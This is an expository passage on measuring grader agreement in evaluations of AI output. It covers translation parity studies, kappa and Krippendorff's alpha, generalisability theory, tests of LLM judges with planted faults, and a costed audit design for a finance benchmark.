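Diederich later turned the five concerns into a rating scale for schools, and testing organisations began training readers with sample essays and agreed scores. Agreement improved a great deal. But someone had to choose what the new readers should value, and the test scores then reflected that choice, so the training did not show which readers had been right in 1961.

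### Professional translators and crowd workers

Machine translation researchers had a similar experience sixty years later. In 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. Their evidence came from bilingual crowd workers. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) points out that the researchers gave few details of the workers' expertise and no agreement figures. It repeated the evaluation with professional translators, who could tell the human translations from the machine ones.

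Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, tested the effect of the graders on a larger scale. They took translations from the 2020 WMT competition, including some by people, and had them graded again in several ways. In one comparison, crowd workers and professional translators used the same scale from 0 to 6. Other professionals marked every error, with 5 points for most major errors and 1 for most minor ones, so a lower total was better. These are some of the results for Chinese-to-English, with each translation's rank among ten in brackets:

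| Translation | Crowd workers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals' error points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translator A | 5.09 (2) | 4.34 (1) | 3.43 (1) |
| Human translator B | 5.03 (7) | 4.29 (2) | 3.62 (2) |
| VolcTrans (machine) | 5.04 (5) | 4.03 (3) | 5.03 (3) |
| THUNLP (machine) | 5.11 (1) | 3.98 (7) | 5.34 (7) |
| Online-B (machine) | 4.83 (10) | 3.89 (10) | 5.85 (10) |

The crowd workers saw almost no difference between the best machine and the human translators, while both groups of professionals rated the two human translations clearly higher. Two of these columns use the same scale, so the difference between them comes mainly from who did the grading, although each passage had three professional ratings and only one from the crowd.

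The original WMT ratings ranked the human translation they included last out of nine translations. Across all nine, the rank correlation between the WMT ratings and the professionals' error points, calculated from the published scores, is about −0.05. Without the human translation it rises to about 0.36, so much of the disagreement was about that one translation. For English-to-German, where researchers and translators provided the original ratings, the rank correlation was about 0.43.

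Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to check. Their study included a German translation that linguists had reworded as much as possible. It ranked last of ten in the original ratings but third in both professional evaluations, ahead of every machine translation. Averaging over thousands of sentences does not remove a shared preference like this, just as it does not remove the taste for polish in the invented example.

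*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes an earlier comparison covering 11 languages, in which crowd workers rated machine translations higher than professionals did and corrected them very little. The researchers who ran it thought that untrained people might miss subtle differences and accept a translation that was hard to improve.

In 2021, WMT's competition for automatic metrics adopted professional error marking as its main standard, and in 2024 the main translation competition adopted a cheaper method in which raters highlight errors before giving a score. The 2020 results are still good evidence about graders, though they provide little evidence about today's translation systems, which are much better. Better systems make the problem worse, because the remaining errors are the ones that untrained readers are most likely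 to miss.

### Spreadsheet errors that inspectors miss

Graders who know the field can still miss faults. In Raymond Panko's study *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), information systems students inspected a spreadsheet in which he had planted errors. They found 63% of the errors when working alone and 83% when working in groups of three.

If every error had been equally easy to find and the students had searched independently, three students together should have found about 95% of the errors. The shortfall suggests that they tended to miss the same ones, though discussion may also have led groups to reject some correct findings.

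Errors that are hard to find can produce agreement. The table shows what happens when two graders search separately for a single error.

| Chance that each grader finds the error | Both find it | Only one finds it | Both miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 20% | 4% | 32% | 64% |

The graders agree more often about the error each has a 20% chance of finding than about the one each has a 50% chance of finding. But when they agree about the harder error, it is usually because they all missed it and judged a faulty workbook to have no fault. A lead expert who also misses the error will confirm their score.

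Panko's inspectors were students with limited time. Experienced modellers would probably do better, but they would be unlikely to find everything. In experiments with accountants, which Panko discusses in his review *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors*, inspectors also missed a large share of planted errors. Researchers can count these misses because they know which errors were planted. An ordinary audit has no such list, so a fault that everybody misses can't be detected from its agreement figures.

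### What a rubric leaves out

Graders who find every fault can still give the wrong score if the rubric doesn't cover some of them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, measured how much a set of rubrics left out. In their benchmark, AI agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. For each paper, one of its authors proposed a direction for the follow-up and set the conditions it had to meet to succeed. An AI model drafted rubrics from these conditions, and the scientists corrected the drafts.

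The scientists later read follow-ups by three agents, without knowing which agent had written each one. They said whether each follow-up met its goal, what a reviewer would criticise, and whether it came close to the original paper in quality and impact. Lee and colleagues split the answers into separate criticisms and checked each against the rubrics and the verdicts of their AI grader, GPT-6 Astra.

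| What the scientists were judging | Criticisms | Covered by the rubrics | Covered, with the same verdict from the AI grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met its goal | 41 | 41 (100%) | 41 (100%) |
| Weaknesses a reviewer would raise | 133 | 125 (94%) | 104 (78%) |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 55 (75%) | 35 (48%) |

The rubrics worked perfectly for their intended purpose, but this is less surprising given that the scientists who judged the papers had also set the conditions. The result shows that the rubrics accurately recorded what each scientist wanted, though a different scientist might have set other conditions.

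For quality and impact, the rubrics and the AI grader together reproduced fewer than half of the criticisms. One scientist complained that a paper didn't tell a story, and no criterion covered that. Another wrote that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it had motivated the new method. Two criteria covered this point, but the AI grader confidently gave the paper good marks on both, citing its many comparisons with earlier methods. The scientist agreed that the comparisons were there but objected that they didn't explain the choice of method.

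The 75% is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 52% to 100%. Because the study counts only criticisms that the scientists made, it doesn't show how often the rubrics penalised something a scientist would have accepted.

Repeating the grading would not have revealed the missing criticisms. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of the 52 submissions used to test its consistency. Lee and colleagues warn that a judge can agree with itself while disagreeing with experts, and so can a team of people. For example, if a rubric for financial models had no criterion for whether a deal's closing date can be changed, graders would all agree to deduct nothing for a fixed date, even though the client couldn't update the workbook.

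### How far one expert can speak for others

Even a careful expert with a good rubric is only one person. Imagine that FrontierFinance had a second lead expert whose scores correlated with the first one's at 0.70. That isn't far-fetched, since finance professionals in SpreadsheetArena agreed only modestly about the same workbooks. Because the graders correlate with the first expert at 0.965, their correlation with the second would have to lie between

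$$0.965 \times 0.70 \pm \sqrt{(1-0.965^2)(1-0.70^2)}$$

which is about 0.49 to 0.86. Graders who match one expert almost perfectly can't match another any better than that if the experts themselves disagree this much.

With a single expert, the audit can't separate the profession's standards from that person's habits. The correlation would rise as the graders learned those habits.

### Can scores be valid without being reliable?

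None of this makes agreement unimportant. The traditional argument is that scores must be reliable before they can support any conclusion, and it has a simple mathematical form. If *R* is the reliability of a grader's scores and the grader's noise is random, then

$$\text{correlation with true quality} \leq \sqrt{R}$$

For one of Diederich's readers, with a reliability of about 0.31, the limit is 0.56, so a single reader's grades could not have tracked good writing closely, however it is defined. For FrontierFinance's graders, the limit is 0.993. Their agreement is high enough that noise is not a serious objection to the scores, which isn't true of many evaluations of AI output.

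In *Can There Be Validity Without Reliability?* (1994), Pamela Moss, who studies educational assessment, disputed the traditional argument. In the usual approach, readers score separate pieces of work independently, often knowing nothing else about the person being assessed, and a formula combines the scores. Moss contrasted this with an approach from hermeneutics, the study of interpretation, in which people who know the context read all the evidence as a whole, propose an interpretation, test it against the parts that don't fit, and then debate it with one another.

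Universities already hire professors in roughly this way. Members of a hiring committee may disagree at first about a candidate, but nobody concludes that the process has failed. One member may have noticed a weakness in the candidate's research that the others missed. In Moss's view, such disagreement can lead to a better judgement, and requiring agreement from the start could push assessors towards simple tasks that are easy to score consistently.

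Her argument fits financial models well. If one of three graders finds 88 hidden rows, the other two should change their scores once they see the rows. A low correlation between the original scores would then be a sign that one grader had looked harder.

Discussion among graders suits a benchmark less well. Readers of FrontierFinance want to compare agents on the same scale, and graders who discuss each workbook at length might apply different standards to each. Discussion can also produce agreement for bad reasons, for example if junior graders defer to the most senior one. Readers would have to trust the group's account of its reasons.

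The psychometrician Robert Mislevy replied to Moss in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?* (2004). He accepted that the usual reliability coefficients don't suit every assessment, but argued that assessors always need some way to show how strongly their evidence supports their conclusions. Moss did not reject that requirement, but she wanted assessors to meet it with documented reasons that other people could challenge. A correlation between total scores doesn't provide those reasons.

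## What should an audit do and report to expose hidden disagreement?

An audit can expose hidden disagreement by keeping each grader's first scores and reporting agreement separately for each category and each practical decision. It should also include some work with known faults, because graders who all miss a fault will still agree with each other. For an audit the size of FrontierFinance, a thorough version would take about 290 hours, and one with only the most useful parts would take just over 200.

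### Agreement on one decision

FrontierFinance's graders wanted to rebuild 8 of the 20 AI workbooks and repair the other 12. Suppose two graders had made this decision independently, and each chose "rebuild" eight times:

| | B: rebuild | B: repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: rebuild | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| A: repair | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 20 |

They agree on 14 of the 20 workbooks, or 70%, but some of that could be luck. If each had picked eight workbooks at random, both would choose "rebuild" 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) and both would choose "repair" 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so they would agree 52% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far the graders got from chance agreement, *P<sub>e</sub>*, towards perfect agreement:

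$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.38$$

Here *P<sub>o</sub>* is the agreement observed.

Most of the criteria in FrontierFinance's buyout rubric have several levels, and a small disagreement matters less than a large one. Weighted kappa allows for this:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum w_{ij} O_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij} E_{ij}}$$

*O<sub>ij</sub>* is the share of workbooks that got level *i* from one grader and level *j* from the other, *E<sub>ij</sub>* is the share expected by chance, and *w<sub>ij</sub>* is the penalty for that disagreement. Linear penalties grow with the distance between levels, and quadratic penalties grow with the square of that distance. Auditability has levels of 30, 20, 10, 5 and 0 points, so if distance is counted in levels, the quadratic penalty for a disagreement between 30 and 0 is 16 times as large as for one between 30 and 20.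 The team should state whether it measured distance in levels or in points, because the point values are unevenly spaced.

Krippendorff's alpha, which SpreadsheetArena used, also works with more than two graders and with missing scores, so it would suit FrontierFinance, where some workbooks had two annotators and others three. For the table above, the observed disagreement is 0.30 and the expected disagreement is about 0.49, so alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.49, or 0.39.

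Alpha and Cohen's kappa can differ for two graders and unordered categories, although James describes them as equivalent in that case. Kappa calculates chance agreement from how often each grader uses each label, while alpha pools the two graders' labels. Suppose grader A wants to rebuild ten of the 20 workbooks and grader B wants to rebuild only two of those ten. Kappa is 0.20, but alpha is only 0.07 because it counts the difference in harshness as disagreement. Alpha is the better choice if the audit will report how many workbooks need rebuilding.

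### High agreement with a low kappa

Suppose the graders check whether each balance sheet balances. Both pass the same 18 of the 20 workbooks, and each fails one that the other passed. They agree on 90% of the workbooks, but two graders who each failed one workbook at random would agree on 90.5% on average. Kappa is therefore −0.05, which means their agreement is slightly worse than chance.

This happened in a study of AI-written fiction. Pham, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Stitching random text fragments into long-form narratives*, had three people judge 30 stories that an AI model had assembled mostly from passages of human-written books. The judges said that a story was relevant to its prompt 92% of the time, yet Fleiss' kappa was only 0.04. These figures imply that two judges agreed about 86% of the time, when chance alone would produce 85%.

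Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. The sample contained so few irrelevant stories that it barely tested whether the judges would recognise one, so the low kappa doesn't show that they were careless.

Pham and colleagues use the paradox to explain all their low kappas, but one of them doesn't fit. When the judges had to say whether a person or an AI had written each story, their answers split 61% to 39%. That is not very lopsided, so the kappa of −0.075 means they really did agree no better than chance.

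Gwet's AC1 calculates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to lopsided results. It is 0.89 for the balance-sheet example, so the same 20 pairs of verdicts give 0.90, −0.05 or 0.89, depending on the statistic. Publishing the four counts avoids having to choose a statistic, and lets readers see that the graders agreed on 18 passes but disagreed on both workbooks that either of them failed.

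Conventional cut-offs don't help much. Landis and Koch's 1977 scale labels a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and one of 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". The kappa of 0.38 for the rebuild decisions is "fair", but with only 20 workbooks its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.79, which spans "poor" to "substantial". James notes that these thresholds are not universally accepted, and cites a proposal to judge agreement by what a repeat of the same task achieves. The number of workbooks the graders disagreed about, 6 of the 20, is more useful to a manager.

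### How much of a score comes from the grader

Kappa measures how much graders disagree but doesn't explain why. Generalisability theory splits the variation in scores by cause. The simplest version has the same three parts as the intraclass correlation: differences between workbooks, differences in graders' leniency, and individual graders' reactions to particular workbooks, along with random error. The theory can add other causes, such as the agent, the task or the day of grading. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) varied five factors and estimated 31 effects, one for each factor and each combination of factors. It reported one coefficient for relative comparisons and another for absolute levels, and a rater's general harshness counts as error only in the second.

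The theory also requires researchers to decide which raters and tasks their conclusions should cover. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats its raters and tasks as samples from larger groups so that its conclusions can extend to other raters and tasks. A bank reading FrontierFinance likewise wants to know what its own analysts would think of the agents' work, and the opinions of a few annotators at S&P Global matter mainly as a guide to that.

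### The emoji benchmark

In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) applied this theory to their own benchmark and found that the benchmark's rankings meant very little. Eight AI models summed up the emotion of Bangla sentences in one to five emojis. Three fluent speakers rated every model's answer to 290 sentences from 1 to 5, for a total of 6,960 ratings.

The three pairwise correlations between annotators were all 0.17 or 0.18, which Sadab and Sakhawat at first described as low but positive agreement. But the annotators used the scale very differently, with average ratings of 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. Krippendorff's alpha, which counts those differences as disagreement, was 0.014.

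The usual analysis still found clear differences between the models. The variation between models (11.85) was about 18.6 times the random variation in individual ratings (0.64), and a ratio that high would almost never occur by chance. This comparison assumes that only these three annotators' opinions matter.

If the annotators are a sample of Bangla speakers, the variation between models should be compared with how much the annotators disagreed about the models. The variation from that disagreement was 20.25, larger than the variation between models. The ratio of model variation to disagreement falls to 0.59, and a ratio at least that high would occur by chance 76% of the time. The usual analysis found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models, but treating the annotators as a sample left none.

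Sadab and Sakhawat then calculated how many annotators a reliable ranking would need, using the generalisability coefficient

$$G = \frac{M}{M + \dfrac{D}{a} + \dfrac{S}{n} + \dfrac{R}{an}}$$

The numerator, *M*, is the variance between the models. The other terms are error from annotators who disagree about the models (*D*), models that do better on some sentences than others (*S*), and everything left over (*R*). The study has *a* annotators and *n* sentences.

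With three annotators and 290 sentences, *G* was 0.336. Adding sentences would shrink the last two error terms but not the first, which is divided only by the number of annotators. The published figures imply that even unlimited sentences would raise *G* only to about 0.35. Reaching the conventional threshold of 0.8 would take 27 annotators.

Even 27 is probably optimistic. The calculation appears to treat the whole observed spread between the models' averages as real, although some of it comes from disagreement among the annotators. The standard method subtracts that part. Here the result is negative, and researchers normally report a negative result as zero. That would make *G* zero for any number of annotators.

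The annotators disagreed partly because some of them liked long answers. One annotator's ranking of the models correlated at 0.95 with the average number of emojis each model used, and another's at −0.26. Leaving out each annotator in turn changed the winner in two cases out of three, and Claude 3 Haiku came first on one of the resulting two-person panels and last on another.

A coefficient can be low even when raters agree, if the AI models they score barely differ. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), one dimension had a *G* of only 0.60 because nearly all the models scored close to the maximum. Publishing the separate variances lets readers see whether a low coefficient comes from rater disagreement or from similar scores across models.

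FrontierFinance's annotators agreed much more closely than these three did, so its rankings are probably safer. But Krumdick and colleagues don't report whether some annotators favoured one agent. Suppose annotators' opinions of GPT-5.4's lead over Opus 4.6 had a standard deviation of 3 points. With a panel of three, the lead would be uncertain by about 1.7 points, however many tasks the panel graded. With a panel of ten, the uncertainty would fall to about 0.9 points.

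### Testing graders on known faults

To find out which faults every grader misses, the team needs some work whose faults it already knows.

Poeltl and colleagues tested MBABench-2.0's LLM judge this way. For each of the 109 criteria that the judge scores, they prepared a clean workbook that clearly met the criterion. The task's author then planted one violation in a copy. The violation had to be unambiguous but not obvious, so that the judge had to inspect the workbook to find it. The judge graded each of the 218 workbooks three times. It raised a false alarm in one of 327 verdicts on clean workbooks and missed the violation in 11 of 327 verdicts on faulty ones (3.4%).

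The judge did worse on real workbooks than in tests with planted violations. Experts graded 12 workbooks made by four agents on all the applicable criteria, and Poeltl and colleagues compared 1,152 of the judge's verdicts with the experts'. The judge was right 96.4% of the time but missed 11.1% of the violations, more than three times the rate for planted ones. This may be partly because it had only one criterion to check in each planted test, while each real workbook required about 96 verdicts. The team had also adjusted the judge after early runs on the planted examples, which probably made its results on them look better than a fresh test would.

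The 96.4% is less impressive than it looks, because the published error rates imply that only about 19% of the verdicts concerned real violations. A judge that never reported a fault would therefore have been right about 81% of the time. The 11.1% matters more to anyone relying on the judge to find faults.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a cruder but still revealing test in *EVOCOWORK*, a benchmark of 240 office tasks in which automated judges score the files an agent produces. For each task, they gave the judge a correct solution, an empty folder, and a set of files with the right names but meaningless contents. The last two should score zero.

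In a separate check of human agreement, two people with professional experience of the software independently decided whether each of 240 real outputs met each requirement, and a third settled any disagreements.

| Type of task (60 of each) | Tasks giving credit for an empty folder | Tasks giving credit for corrupt files | Alpha between human raters | Average gap between judge and human scores, in points |
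|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentations | 0 | 0 | 0.969 | 9.6 |
| Documents | 7 | 7 | 0.994 | 8.5 |
| Spreadsheets | 15 | 16 | 0.981 | 3.8 |
| Several file types | 0 | 0 | 0.983 | 7.4 |

The human raters agreed almost perfectly, but their agreement could not have revealed that a quarter of the spreadsheet judges gave credit for submitting nothing. The credit was small, 5% to 25% of the marks across the document and spreadsheet tasks. Yet the spreadsheet judges came closest to human scores on real outputs, while the presentation judges, which passed every test with invalid files, were the furthest away. Liu and colleagues conclude that comparing judges with human scores can't replace testing them with invalid files, or vice versa.

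Their alphas may also be high partly because of how they chose the outputs. They sampled equally from four levels of difficulty and deliberately included very good and very bad work, including some with missing files. Raters can easily agree that a missing file fails its requirements.

A FrontierFinance audit could test people in a similar way. The benchmark already has an expert-checked reference workbook for each task, so someone could copy one workbook of each of the five types and plant four faults in each copy, such as a typed-in interest figure, a formula that points to the wrong year, or a balance check that always shows "OK". A grader who found 14 of the 20 faults would have a detection rate of 70%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%. That is imprecise, but enough to show whether graders miss a few faults or half of them. The team could also see which faults nobody found. If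 graders find planted faults more easily than natural ones, as MBABench-2.0's judge did, their true detection rate will be lower.

### A design for the grading

The same graders should score the human and AI workbooks, so that differences in leniency between graders can't create a gap between the two groups. They should not know who made each workbook. Liu and colleagues removed file names that identified the agent and shuffled the order of the outputs. A workbook's contents may still reveal its author, for example if it has 88 hidden rows of white text, so graders should guess who made each workbook after scoring it. If they usually guess correctly, the audit should report that the blinding failed.

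Graders should submit their scores before seeing anyone else's, and the team should keep those scores unchanged. Graders can practise on other workbooks first. Liu and colleagues had all their raters score eight practice outputs and discuss the rubric, then discarded the practice ratings.

Discussion is still valuable once the first scores have been saved. In Shi, Jie and colleagues' *Trace2Eval* (2026), which evaluates coding agents, two people score each piece of work separately on 11 dimensions and write down their reasons. A third person reads both sets of reasons, inspects the work and decides the final score. That score is probably better than either of the first two, but only the first two can show how well people agree. Shi and colleagues also revised their scoring instructions until the human scorers agreed closely. An audit that does this should measure agreement again on new work,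 because the revised instructions may fit the practice examples better than they fit other work.

At least two experts who did not write the rubric should score some of the same workbooks, so the audit can measure how much experts differ.

Finally, the graders should log each disagreement by criterion, with both scores, the cells involved and the reason. If one grader missed a typed-in date, graders need more time or better software. If both saw it and disagreed about how much it mattered, the audit should report both opinions. If they interpreted the criterion differently, someone should rewrite it. STREAM's reporting standard accepts a written description of disagreements when there are too few items for a statistic, but a log would be useful for an audit of any size.

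### What it would cost for FrontierFinance

The plan below covers the same 30 workbooks and allows 2.5 hours for each full grading. For one task of each type, the experts would score the professional's workbook and both agents' workbooks, 15 in total.

| Work | Full gradings | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Two primary graders score all 30 workbooks | 60 | 150 |
| Two experts score 15 workbooks | 30 | 75 |
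| Each primary grader rescores three workbooks a month later | 6 | 15 |
| All four people spend an hour on each of five workbooks with planted faults | – | 20 |
| The primary graders discuss each workbook for half an hour and log disagreements | – | 30 |
| Total | 96 | 290 |

Planting the faults would take a few more hours. For comparison, the professionals spent 183 hours building their ten workbooks. The published audit had 48 scorecards for AI work and at least ten for human work, which would have taken about 145 hours at 2.5 hours each. Krumdick and colleagues say only that grading took over 50 hours, so each scorecard may take less than 2.5 hours, and the plan may take less time than estimated here.

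### A model results table

The results could look like this invented example. Differences are the first person's score minus the second's, in percentage points, and the limits of agreement contain about 95% of the differences.

| Measure | Graders A and B, 30 workbooks | Grader A and expert C, 15 workbooks | Experts C and D, 15 workbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of total scores | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
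| Average difference, all workbooks | 1.5 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Average difference, human workbooks | 1.5 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Average difference, AI workbooks | 1.5 | 4.5 | −1.0 |
| Limits of agreement, total | −4.4 to 7.4 | −3.9 to 9.9 | −8.8 to 6.8 |
| Limits of agreement, data retrieval | −5 to 6 | −6 to 7 | −7 to 6 |
| Limits of agreement, construction | −20 to 24 | −8 to 34 | −27 to 23 |
| "Rebuild" chosen by both / first only / second only / neither | 6 / 4 / 3 / 17 | 3 / 1 / 4 / 7 | 5 / 2 / 2 / 6 |
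| Kappa for "rebuild" | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

The rows below the top one show that A and C score human work alike, but A scores AI work 4.5 points higher than C does. An audit that published only the top row would hide this and look excellent. If A's scores put the professionals 6 points ahead of the agents, C's would put them 10.5 points ahead. Most of the disagreement is in the construction row.

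The last column, which compares experts C and D, is a baseline for judging the others. C and D disagree about whether to rebuild 4 of their 15 workbooks, so we can't reasonably expect grader A, who disagrees with C about 5, to match C perfectly. With only one expert, the auditors would have blamed A for all five disagreements.

Poeltl and colleagues compared two LLM judges in much this way. The judges' scores for 303 workbooks correlated at 0.901, and the stronger judge scored them 1.9 points lower on average. The gap between two of the agents was 11.3 points with one judge and 11.6 with the other. Readers can tell from these figures that switching to the stronger judge would lower the scores slightly but hardly change the gap between those agents.

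Krumdick and colleagues could fill in part of the first column from the annotators' original scorecards, without any new grading.

### What to cut first

If 290 hours is too many, the audit should first cut the experts' scoring of categories on which people already agree, such as data retrieval. Having the experts only score construction and decide whether to rebuild would save 45 hours, if this took an hour per workbook. The audit could no longer compare total scores with the experts', but that matters less once the same graders score both human and AI work.

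Next, the second grader could fully grade only half of the workbooks and spend an hour on each of the others, grading just construction and the rebuild decision. This would save another 22.5 hours. One person should fully grade all three workbooks for a given task, so that differences in leniency don't affect the comparison between the professional and the agents. If the differences between graders' total scores vary about as much as in FrontierFinance, having 15 pairs of scores instead of 30 would make each limit of agreement uncertain by about 3 points instead of 2.

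Dropping the one-month rescoring saves 15 hours. Without it, the audit could not separate a grader's own inconsistency from disagreement between graders, but rescoring six workbooks would have measured that inconsistency only roughly. These three cuts bring the total to about 208 hours.

An audit that has to drop steps should drop the planted faults and the second expert last, because no other step in the plan can reveal shared blind spots or disagreement between experts. Blinding, keeping the first scores and publishing the counts take almost no extra work.

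The 82 hours saved could cover about three more tasks, since a professional needs about 18 hours to build each workbook and one person needs 7.5 hours to grade the three versions. Going from 10 tasks to 13 would narrow the confidence interval for the professionals' lead by about an eighth. Adding tasks is a better use of the time if the main question is who scores higher on average. If the question is whether a bank could check and maintain the agents' work, the audit needs more people to examine how the existing workbooks were built.
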